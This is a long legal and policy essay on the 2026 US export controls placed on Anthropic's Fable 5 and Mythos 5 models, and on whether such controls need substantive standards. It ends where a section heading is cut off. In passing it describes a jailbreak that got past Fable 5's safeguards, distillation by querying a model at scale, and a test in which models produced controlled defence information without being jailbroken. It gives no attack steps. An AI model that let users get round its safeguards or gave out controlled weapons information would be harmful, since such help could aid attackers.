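# Substantive standards for US export controls on AI models: whether to have them and what they would say

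## How the US came to restrict AI models through export controls

Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The United States has used them for decades on items such as lasers, avionics and advanced computer chips. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department extended them to finished AI models and to the use of those models over the internet. It told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that foreign nationals could not use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30. It has not published a test for deciding whether to restrict those models or future ones.

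Companies, lawyers and policy groups have argued since then over how to limit this power. One option is a substantive standard, a rule stating what must be true of a model or its risks before the government may restrict it.

### The law and its vocabulary

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department its present authority to control exports of items with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and handles the licences. The system relies mostly on a list in which BIS sorts controlled items into numbered categories. Because the list is public, an exporter can usually tell before shipping whether it needs a licence by checking the item's category, the destination and the customer.

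That list hardly covered AI models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added a category for model weights, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. When Anthropic released its two models in June 2026, no category covered them.

BIS has a faster instrument for single cases, the is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export, without a public rulemaking first. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters were confidential but narrow, covering sales to particular customers, mostly in China, whom officials suspected of links to weapons of mass destruction.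 A public rule often followed.

Export controls can restrict what a company shares with its own employees inside the United States. If a company in San Francisco gives controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, BIS treats this as an export to Canada, called a "deemed export". The engineer's citizenship or permanent residence determines which country the export is to.

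How much control a developer keeps over an AI model depends on whether it gives customers a copy or remote access. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Most customers have only remote access. They send prompts to the developer's servers and receive answers, but the weights stay on the servers. The developer can filter and record this traffic, and can cut it off.

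BIS had long held that remote use is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau took the view that using software in the cloud falls outside the rules if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

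### The June 2 executive order

The events of June began with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies under a programme called Project Glasswing, and held it back from general release.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. As part of the measurement process, the director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model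 in development meets that designation, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the public normally gets a model even later. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the delay before public release can therefore exceed a month. They add that an earlier draft had a 90-day window, and that the signed order doesn't penalize developers that don't participate or give any authority to delay or block a release. The order also doesn't define a covered frontier model, which the Congressional Research Service raised for lawmakers in July in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

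Trump's order included a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two such models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, calls this a stark contradiction in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It surely was one as a matter of policy, but the requirement did not contradict the order's text, because the disclaimer covers only what that one section authorises and a later clause preserves the authority other laws give to the departments. Commerce acted under its ECRA authority, which the order left intact. The order's last section also denies anyone a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not have sued on the disclaimer anyway.

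### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts by rivals to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It released Mythos 5 only to the Glasswing partners, without the cyber safeguards, so that they could use the model's full abilities for defence.

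A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with government officials before the launch and had received their approval (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Three days later, on June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick relied on export control provisions on emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence, but lawyers immediately questioned whether either provision covers remote access.

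Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, while News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right, because he named a category of risk that the regulation already contains but did not explain what about these two models created it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, likewise says that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had supplied evidence only orally.

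The evidence concerned a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block) that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. Its importance is still disputed. The administration partly blamed Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Lawrence that the company's reaction to the warning had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

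Others suspected a grudge against Anthropic, which earlier in the year had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had then designated the company a supply chain risk. The public record doesn't establish the motive, and without published criteria, outsiders have no standard to check the decision against.

The letter left Americans free to use both models, but they lost access too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, as the company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The only sure way to keep foreigners out was to suspend access for everyone. Foreign governments also lost access. The European Union had negotiated for weeks and was offered access to Mythos in early June, but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's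 latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Commerce made the decision alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How the controls came off

On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials almost daily. Bloomberg published the text of Lutnick's letter on June 16. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to strike down the directive.

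Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter on June 26. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, or its own foreign staff. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, but he didn't say what that commitment involved. He kept the right to change the list at any time.

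Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction, so for four days the public could not use it, even though approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials were worried about who had access to a dangerous capability, since they had vetted the organisations and could not vet the public. It also shows that Commerce was by then controlling access customer by customer.

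Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported jailbreak. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access, including for partners abroad.

Accounts of how long the episode lasted differ because they use different end dates. The controls were in force from June 12 to June 30 (18 days), while the public had no access to Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1 (19 days). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the duration down to two weeks.

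### GPT-5.6: a restriction without a letter

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced a new family of models, GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch but began with a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this. The company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand.

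The request followed concerns at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), drawing on a report in The Information, adds that the administration would approve customers case by case and that its criteria were unclear. On July 8, Axios reported that OpenAI had permission for a broad launch.

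OpenAI received no known export control order and was formally free to refuse the officials' request. The Center for American Progress argues that it was free in name only, because it had just seen what happened to a competitor. The evidence for this is the timing, two weeks after the Anthropic letter, and no document or statement from OpenAI confirms it. Still, OpenAI was about to release a model with strong cyber abilities, so it probably considered the precedent. If that inference holds, a standard that covered only formal export restrictions would miss cases like this one, in which officials got a similar result by asking.

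### The framework that nobody outside has read

The executive order's 60-day deadline passed on August 1, and an official said the framework was done (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On August 4 the White House convened OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to go through it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) reported the same day as the meeting that the White House had no plans to make it public. The public and much of the industry did not learn which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

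A few details of the White House's plan to vet AI models reached the press. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on August 5 that the plan would leave out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The same day, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reported that officials were considering including them.

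The administration has defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document was still evolving. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the announcement that the document was final. National security is a stronger reason, since publishing a cyber benchmark might help a developer or an adversary prepare for the test, but it does not justify withholding the whole document. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but told The Daily Signal that there is "no good reason to hide how the program works".

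Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), lists the participating companies and the framework's legal authority among the information the group seeks. A week after the suit, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The first batch of records in the lawsuit ran to 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that almost all of it was blacked out.

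On October 30 the government refused the rest, withholding 30 records in full, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that officials had to supply with the refusal. One of the records is the framework itself, a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31. Another is a May draft of an executive order, which the government cites as its record on the framework's legal authority.

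The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from June 25, so officials were approving customers five weeks before the date on the final framework, and one day before both the GPT-5.6 preview and the partial return of Mythos 5.

In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had struck in September. By then, no court had ruled on the withheld records, and the full text had not leaked. The public's knowledge of the framework comes from the June order, the August press reports and the index.

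### Substance and procedure

Many critics of these events want better procedure. The Center for American Progress, for instance, wants Congress to attach mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override to any restriction on a model. Such reforms govern how officials impose a restriction and how a company can challenge it. For example, a law could require Commerce to send the company its reasons in writing within seven days. Anthropic would then have had an explanation by June 19, but Commerce could have given any reason, even that someone had once got past a filter.

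A substantive standard limits the reasons for which the government can restrict a model. Suppose Congress allowed a restriction only where a model gives attackers an ability they cannot already get from other available models. Commerce would then have had to compare Fable 5 with its rivals before Lutnick signed anything. If it had found no such ability, the restriction would have been unlawful even if the department had explained it promptly.

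## The criteria that export control law already contains

Congress has already written part of that comparison into law. Section 4811 of ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), allows export controls "only to the extent necessary" to stop an item from adding significantly to another country's military potential in a way that harms US security, or to significantly advance US foreign policy. Officials must first fully consider the effect on the US economy. They should also focus on core technologies that could pose a serious threat, and make clear to people outside the government which items are controlled.

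Section 4811 also states that controls the United States imposes alone are generally less effective when foreign suppliers widely offer the same item, so Congress wanted such controls limited to protecting specific American interests. A later section requires Commerce to set up a process for checking whether a foreign item is good enough and plentiful enough to make a control ineffective.

This comes close to a test of added risk, but it concerns only foreign items. Anthropic's main defence in June was that other public models could find the same software flaws. Its example, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A hacker abroad could use GPT-5.5 over the internet, but ECRA's provisions on availability do not cover it because it is American. Anthropic would have had to argue that restricting its own models was not "necessary" while GPT-5.5 remained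 available.

Statements of policy often have little legal force, but this one ends by allowing Commerce to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the section. Read literally, that would forbid a control that served security but ignored foreign availability. But the objectives conflict, since a control that protects a military advantage will often reduce American exporters' sales. Congress did not rank the objectives, define "necessary" or require a written finding for each control. Commerce can therefore say that it considered every objective, and a company has no written finding it can use to dispute that.

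### Emerging technology and the interim power

Lutnick's letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR as its authorities. The first concerns emerging technology and has its own criteria.

Section 4817(a) requires the president to run a regular process in which several agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how a technology is developing in foreign countries, how export controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well the controls would limit its spread abroad. The process must include a public notice and comment period. Section 4817(b)(1) requires Commerce to control the "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Commerce can use interim controls, such as an is-informed letter, before it publishes a rule.

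The three factors are the nearest thing in current law to a substantive standard for AI models. *AI Export Controls*, a student note in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (Cremean 2025), applied them to AI and concluded that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. The note predates Fable 5, and its argument draws on how openly developers share AI software. The factors might favour a control on a closed model that was well ahead of foreign rivals, but officials would first have to establish that lead.

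Commerce does not seem to have done this for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kessler testified that no interagency review preceded the letter, which is hard to reconcile with a power that depends on an interagency process. What he said about is-informed letters in general has better support, because under another section of ECRA, Commerce is to consult other departments only "as appropriate".

Four House members, two from each party, raised the problem in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had evaluated all models against one standard.

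The government can answer that an interim control has to come quickly, because a comment period before an urgent letter would give everyone time to use the dangerous model. Officials could add that they had identified AI as an emerging technology long before June, since Cremean notes that the government had flagged it as high-risk.

The argument is reasonable as policy but fits the statute's text poorly. Congress attached interim controls to technology that the agencies have already identified, so the interim period runs from identification to the published rule. If flagging "AI" years ago were enough to count as identification, the three factors would not limit a decision about any particular model.

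Commerce also has to consider restricted countries, likely uses and likely users when it sets the level of a control under section 4817. A single requirement for everyone from Canada to North Korea does not appear to reflect those factors. According to Mayer Brown, the department could instead have worked out the technical parameters that concerned it and published them under 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the main control list. Other developers could then have checked their own models against the entry.

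### A military intelligence rule applied to everyone

The letter's second authority came from *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, a 2021 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The current text, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is meant for military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Paragraph (b), which Lutnick cited, lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" even when the exporter has no such knowledge, if BIS finds an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be used for, or diverted to, military intelligence in those countries.

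The rule defines both forbidden uses and forbidden users. A military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining weapons and certain other military items in support of a military intelligence organisation. Using Fable 5 to break into a power company might not qualify, but the government doesn't have to show a forbidden use, because the rule also covers the risk that an item reaches a military intelligence organisation, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Mayer Brown, otherwise sceptical of the letter, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding a factual basis.

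The test's weak point is that the regulation does not define "unacceptable". BIS does not have to estimate how likely diversion is or how much harm would follow, or consider whether the GRU could get the same help from another model. The rule also applies to any item subject to the EAR, so it sets no capability threshold for models.

Its only firm limit is geographic, and Lutnick's letter exceeded it by requiring a licence for every foreign national in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented under these provisions. The best defence of this breadth is that Anthropic could not tell who its users were. A GRU officer could open an account from France under a false name, so a control on Russian addresses alone would be easy to evade. Rozenshtein expects the government to defend a blanket ban on such preventive grounds, and says the government would then have to show that Anthropic's safeguards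 were inadequate.

That defence has some force for anonymous accounts on a public service. It has much less for Anthropic's foreign employees or the Glasswing partners using Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew who they were. The defence is also too broad. The same officer could pose as an American, and most popular online services have users the provider cannot identify. If uncertainty about users were enough, BIS could extend restrictions on listed countries to the whole world whenever it liked.

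Under the regulation, BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. This makes sense for a sale to Russian military intelligence, but because the regulation was used worldwide, the presumption would on its face also have applied if Anthropic had asked to let a Canadian employee keep working on Fable 5.

Lutnick kept using the rule's language as he withdrew the controls. His June 26 letter said the department had evaluated "diversion risks", Axios reported. He based the final withdrawal on the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier, so Commerce seems to have treated better safeguards as reducing the risk. Neither the rule nor the letters establish how much better the safeguards had to be.

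### Whether remote use is an export

Both authorities apply only to exports and related transfers. Under ECRA, exports include sending an item (a commodity, software or technology) out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter also covered moving the models between or within foreign countries.

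A remote user does not receive a copy of the model, so the government has to identify something else that the user received. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either one orally or in writing. Someone using Fable 5 sees only its answers, not the weights, architecture or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

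#### The three advisory opinions

In its first opinion on cloud services, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered a company that rented out computing power for customers to run their own programs. It concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR because the company sent customers no commodity, software or technology. The company therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

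In the second opinion, BIS concluded that cloud providers with foreign IT employees are not making deemed exports of the data that customers store with them, according to a law firm's alert (Nixon Peabody 2011).

The third opinion concerns the service closest to an AI model. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), customers used the provider's own software, with all its features, on the provider's servers. BIS found no export of software, because users sent in data and received processed data back. The exchange looks much the same when a customer uses Fable 5.

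But the 2014 opinion also gives the government its best basis for arguing that a model's answers are exports of technology. BIS wrote that there "may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when. The 2009 opinion warns that different facts may lead to different obligations, and neither opinion considered software that could write new attack code on request. The government could therefore make this argument while accepting all three opinions.

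#### Object code and distillation

The rules for ordinary software favour Anthropic. BIS's definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, which is the form of a program that computers run. People mostly can't read it, unlike the source code that programmers write. An American company can therefore give a Canadian colleague in San Francisco a working program without making a deemed export to Canada. It would be strange if letting that colleague send questions to a program on a server counted as one. The exclusion helps only with people inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export.

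The Harvard essay expects Commerce to respond by citing distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so the risk is real. Commerce would argue that if enough answers can reproduce some of a model's abilities, access to the model amounts to a slow release of the technology.

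The essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet BIS does not treat object code as source code. This is a good answer to the claim that every session is a release, but it is weaker when a customer runs millions of queries to train a competing model, because the transfer may actually be taking place there. A control aimed at distillation would target such traffic. The June dispute, however, was about a jailbreak, which a single user could exploit.

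#### Answers as technology

Under a different theory, a model may be exporting technology whenever it gives a foreign user information that the EAR control, whether or not anyone released the model itself. The EAR control information needed to develop, produce or use certain items, and Rozenshtein suggests that the rules could cover answers that help someone build or use tools for cyberattacks.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for this view. A missile schematic is equally dangerous whether it comes from an engineer or a chatbot, and the legal definitions depend on the content. The article treats the developer as the likely exporter because the developer decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. Civil liability is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

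The article also reports a test by the Law Reform Institute. An expert helped the institute judge whether models from four leading American developers would produce information that probably falls under the separate rules for defence items. Every model did so in at least one category when asked plain questions, without a jailbreak. The testers did not build anything to check that the information was correct, so the result shows only that the problem exists.

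This is the government's most promising theory, but Lutnick did not use it in the letter. He imposed a licence requirement on the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help someone build or use. The theory also covers only answers that contain controlled technology, so it would not cover a request to fix a spreadsheet. To justify a ban on all use, the government would again have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. And if the Law Reform Institute's results are right, the theory applies to every leading American developer, so it is a poor explanation for restricting only one.

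#### The exception for published material

The EAR do not cover information and software that are already published. The Harvard essay says this exception could plausibly exempt Anthropic, since Fable 5 was on general release. I don't think it covers Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, and I doubt it covers Fable 5 either. The exception applies to what is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, and Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but never published its weights. Just Security adds that an answer written for one user is not a publication either. The exception would suit an open model much better.

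ECRA also bars Commerce from controlling items that are exempt under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute. Those items include "informational materials" such as publications. Sections 4813(b) and 4817(b)(4)(A) of ECRA both import this limit, although the Harvard essay describes it as one that the EAR lack. A court would still have to decide whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

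#### How strong the government's case is

Commerce's legal argument was strongest for Anthropic's own staff. Weights are the clearest example of controlled technology in an AI model, and a foreign engineer who works with them directly may well receive a release of that technology. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would also have excluded some of the researchers who could fix the jailbreak.

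Another route, section 744.6 of the EAR, might not require a release. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricts what Americans may do in support of certain foreign military intelligence services. In its 2009 opinion, the bureau said that an earlier version of this section could apply to cloud services even when they were not exports, but only if the provider knew it was directly assisting a forbidden activity. Section 744.6 could support an order to cut off a known GRU account, but not an order to cut off a whole country such as Canada.

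The letter therefore looks too broad under the rules as BIS had interpreted them for 17 years. A narrower letter, covering only access to weights or answers about named controlled items, would have had a much better chance.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS issue licences and impose penalties for remote access, separately from exports. The bill's supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they could not buy. The bill was still pending in the Senate in late June, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

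Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims, so the bill does not prove that Commerce lacked this power in June.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would settle most of the argument about releases. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. That definition would cover a Canadian in Chicago who uses a model on a server in Virginia. The bill would also extend the is-informed power, so Commerce could restrict remote access by letter.

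The bill would add very little substance. Remote access falls under it if the commerce secretary determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The secretary would not have to compare the model with its rivals or weigh its safeguards. Section 4811's general policies would apply to remote access, with the same weaknesses as before.

The bill does require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk a planned regulation addresses, how the regulation would address it and how it might affect the economy. That duty covers regulations, so a secretary who acted by is-informed letter, as Lutnick did, could apparently avoid it.

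The Senate version is narrower. PRIA's legislative tracker summary, *Remote Access Security Act*, describes it as covering items on the Commerce Control List that foreign actors reach through rented cloud infrastructure. Since no category on that list covered Fable 5, the Senate version would probably not have authorised the June letter. The House version would give Commerce a clear power over remote access but almost no new criteria for using it.

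### What a court can still review

A company that disagrees with a federal agency usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). This law requires agencies to give notice of most new rules and consider comments. It also lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary, lack a reasoned explanation or exceed the agency's authority.

Section 4821 of ECRA exempts export controls from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Anthropic could not have used the APA to argue that Commerce ignored GPT-5.5, misjudged the jailbreak or failed to explain its decision. ECRA's own requirements, such as the comment period in section 4817(a), still apply, but the exemption removes the usual way to enforce them.

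Companies can still bring an ultra vires claim, which argues that Commerce acted entirely outside its legal powers. FedEx argued in *Federal Express v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020) that the department could not hold a carrier liable for illegal shipments when the carrier did not know what they contained. The US District Court for the District of Columbia considered the claim and dismissed it, and an appeals court agreed in 2022. A company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers, which is much harder than showing that it misread the law.

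Under this standard, some objections to the June letter are much more likely to succeed than others. The argument that section 4817(b)(1) covers only identified technology has a chance because it rests on express words. The argument that a rule about named countries cannot cover the world also has a chance. A dispute over whether the risk was "unacceptable" has almost no chance, because the regulation contains no criterion a judge could use to review that decision.

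Constitutional claims, including retaliation claims, also remain available. They have had mixed results in Anthropic's fight over the Pentagon's supply chain designation, which did not concern export controls. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California found unlawful retaliation in August. In September a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security reasons for excluding Claude, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

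A company could also ignore a letter and defend itself later, because ECRA guarantees a hearing under the APA's hearing rules before Commerce imposes a civil penalty. Few companies would take the risk. The 2019 text of the statute sets the civil fine for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

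The only known challenge to the June 12 letter is a suit that Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, filed in the federal district court in Washington. The company argues that the order went beyond what ECRA, the sanctions statute and the APA allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argues that the models and their answers are protected informational materials. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction.

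Section 4821 is a direct obstacle to the APA claim, so Legion's better argument is that remote access is not an export and Commerce had no power over it. Legion must also show that the government caused its injury. It lost access to a model it had a contractual right to use, but the letter was addressed to Anthropic, and Anthropic itself switched Fable 5 off for Americans too.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government has a strong argument that the case is moot. Legion could reply that an agency should not escape review by withdrawing a challenged order, particularly when Commerce still claims the power to issue another. No ruling has been reported, so the legal questions about the June letter remain open.

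## Whether fair procedure is enough without substantive standards

If a judge had agreed with Legion that the June letter was too broad, Commerce could have written a narrower one the next day and justified it with the same undefined "unacceptable risk". Many reformers would give the company notice, written reasons and an appeal. How much these procedures help depends on what the person hearing the appeal has to decide.

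### The June order with an appeal but no criterion

Suppose Congress had passed such a law in May 2026 without changing the grounds for a restriction. Commerce hears about the Amazon jailbreak, sends Anthropic the evidence and gives it two days to respond. The department then issues a signed finding that researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, that the model helped them find software flaws, and that this creates an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Anthropic appeals to an independent reviewer with a security clearance and technical staff.

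The reviewer could rerun the jailbreak to establish whether it worked, and search the records to establish whether the flaws were new or, as Anthropic maintained, already known. If officials had misread Amazon's report, the reviewer would probably catch the mistake. The reviewer might also rule on whether remote use is an export.

But suppose the two sides come to agree that the jailbreak works but is narrow, that the flaws were minor, and that GPT-5.5 finds them too. Anthropic argues that restricting Fable 5 therefore achieves nothing. Commerce argues that a second model with the same ability gives a hostile intelligence service a second chance, and that people who have found a narrow jailbreak may later find a broad one. Either view is defensible as policy. The law in this example gives the reviewer no reason to prefer one, because it doesn't mention other models or how serious a jailbreak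 must be. The reviewer can defer to Commerce, as most would, or overrule it based on a personal view of national security.

Without substantive standards, Anthropic also wouldn't know what to fix. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". A company can win a hearing on whether its new filter works and still not know whether the filter is enough.

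Defenders of procedure can reasonably reply that courts routinely review decisions under vague statutes by requiring agencies to give reasons. An agency that restricts Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5 has to explain the difference, then apply the same reasoning to the next model or explain why not. Over enough cases, these explanations form a test without anyone having to write it in advance.

This requires many public cases, though. Commerce is known to have sent one such letter about finished models, and its informal dealings with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 produced no decision that anyone could appeal. A ruling on Fable 5 might come when hardly anyone still uses it. Courts are especially deferential on national security, so they would be slow to develop their own test. Meanwhile, the first few companies would bear the cost of finding out what the law meant.

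Procedure would still have improved matters in June. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Anthropic could have appealed a written finding instead of spending nineteen days in private negotiation, and that an expiry date would have kept the order from becoming an open-ended bargaining chip. Both points hold without a substantive standard. The essay also claims that everyone would have known whether Amazon's findings were serious enough to justify intervention, but this holds only if the government has published such a standard.

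### The same order with a criterion but no procedure

Suppose Congress had adopted the comparison with other available models as its criterion but required no notice, finding or appeal. Lutnick could still have sent almost the same letter on June 12, adding only a sentence asserting that the models met the test.

Anthropic would have disputed the facts. Rozenshtein sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic described a few minor flaws that the government knew about before the launch and that other public models could find. Under this criterion, the letter might be lawful if Sacks's account is right, but would be unlawful if Anthropic's is. With no finding and no appeal, Commerce itself would have chosen between the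 two accounts, on evidence it had described to the company only orally.

A substantive standard makes procedure more important, because the outcome depends on facts that someone has to establish. Existing law already contains standards without adequate procedure. Section 4811 of ECRA allows controls only to the extent necessary, but companies have almost no way to enforce that limit. The June executive order also calls for a threshold for covered frontier models, but the threshold is classified, so a developer cannot tell when officials have misapplied it.

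Selective use is another problem. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. If five models met the statutory test, Commerce could restrict only the one whose maker had quarrelled with the Pentagon, without ever explaining why it left the other four alone.

The criterion would still do some good, because government lawyers would read it before drafting a letter, and some would tell the secretary not to send one. But their advice would restrain only officials who want to obey the law, and Congress also has to plan for those who don't.

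### What members of Congress asked

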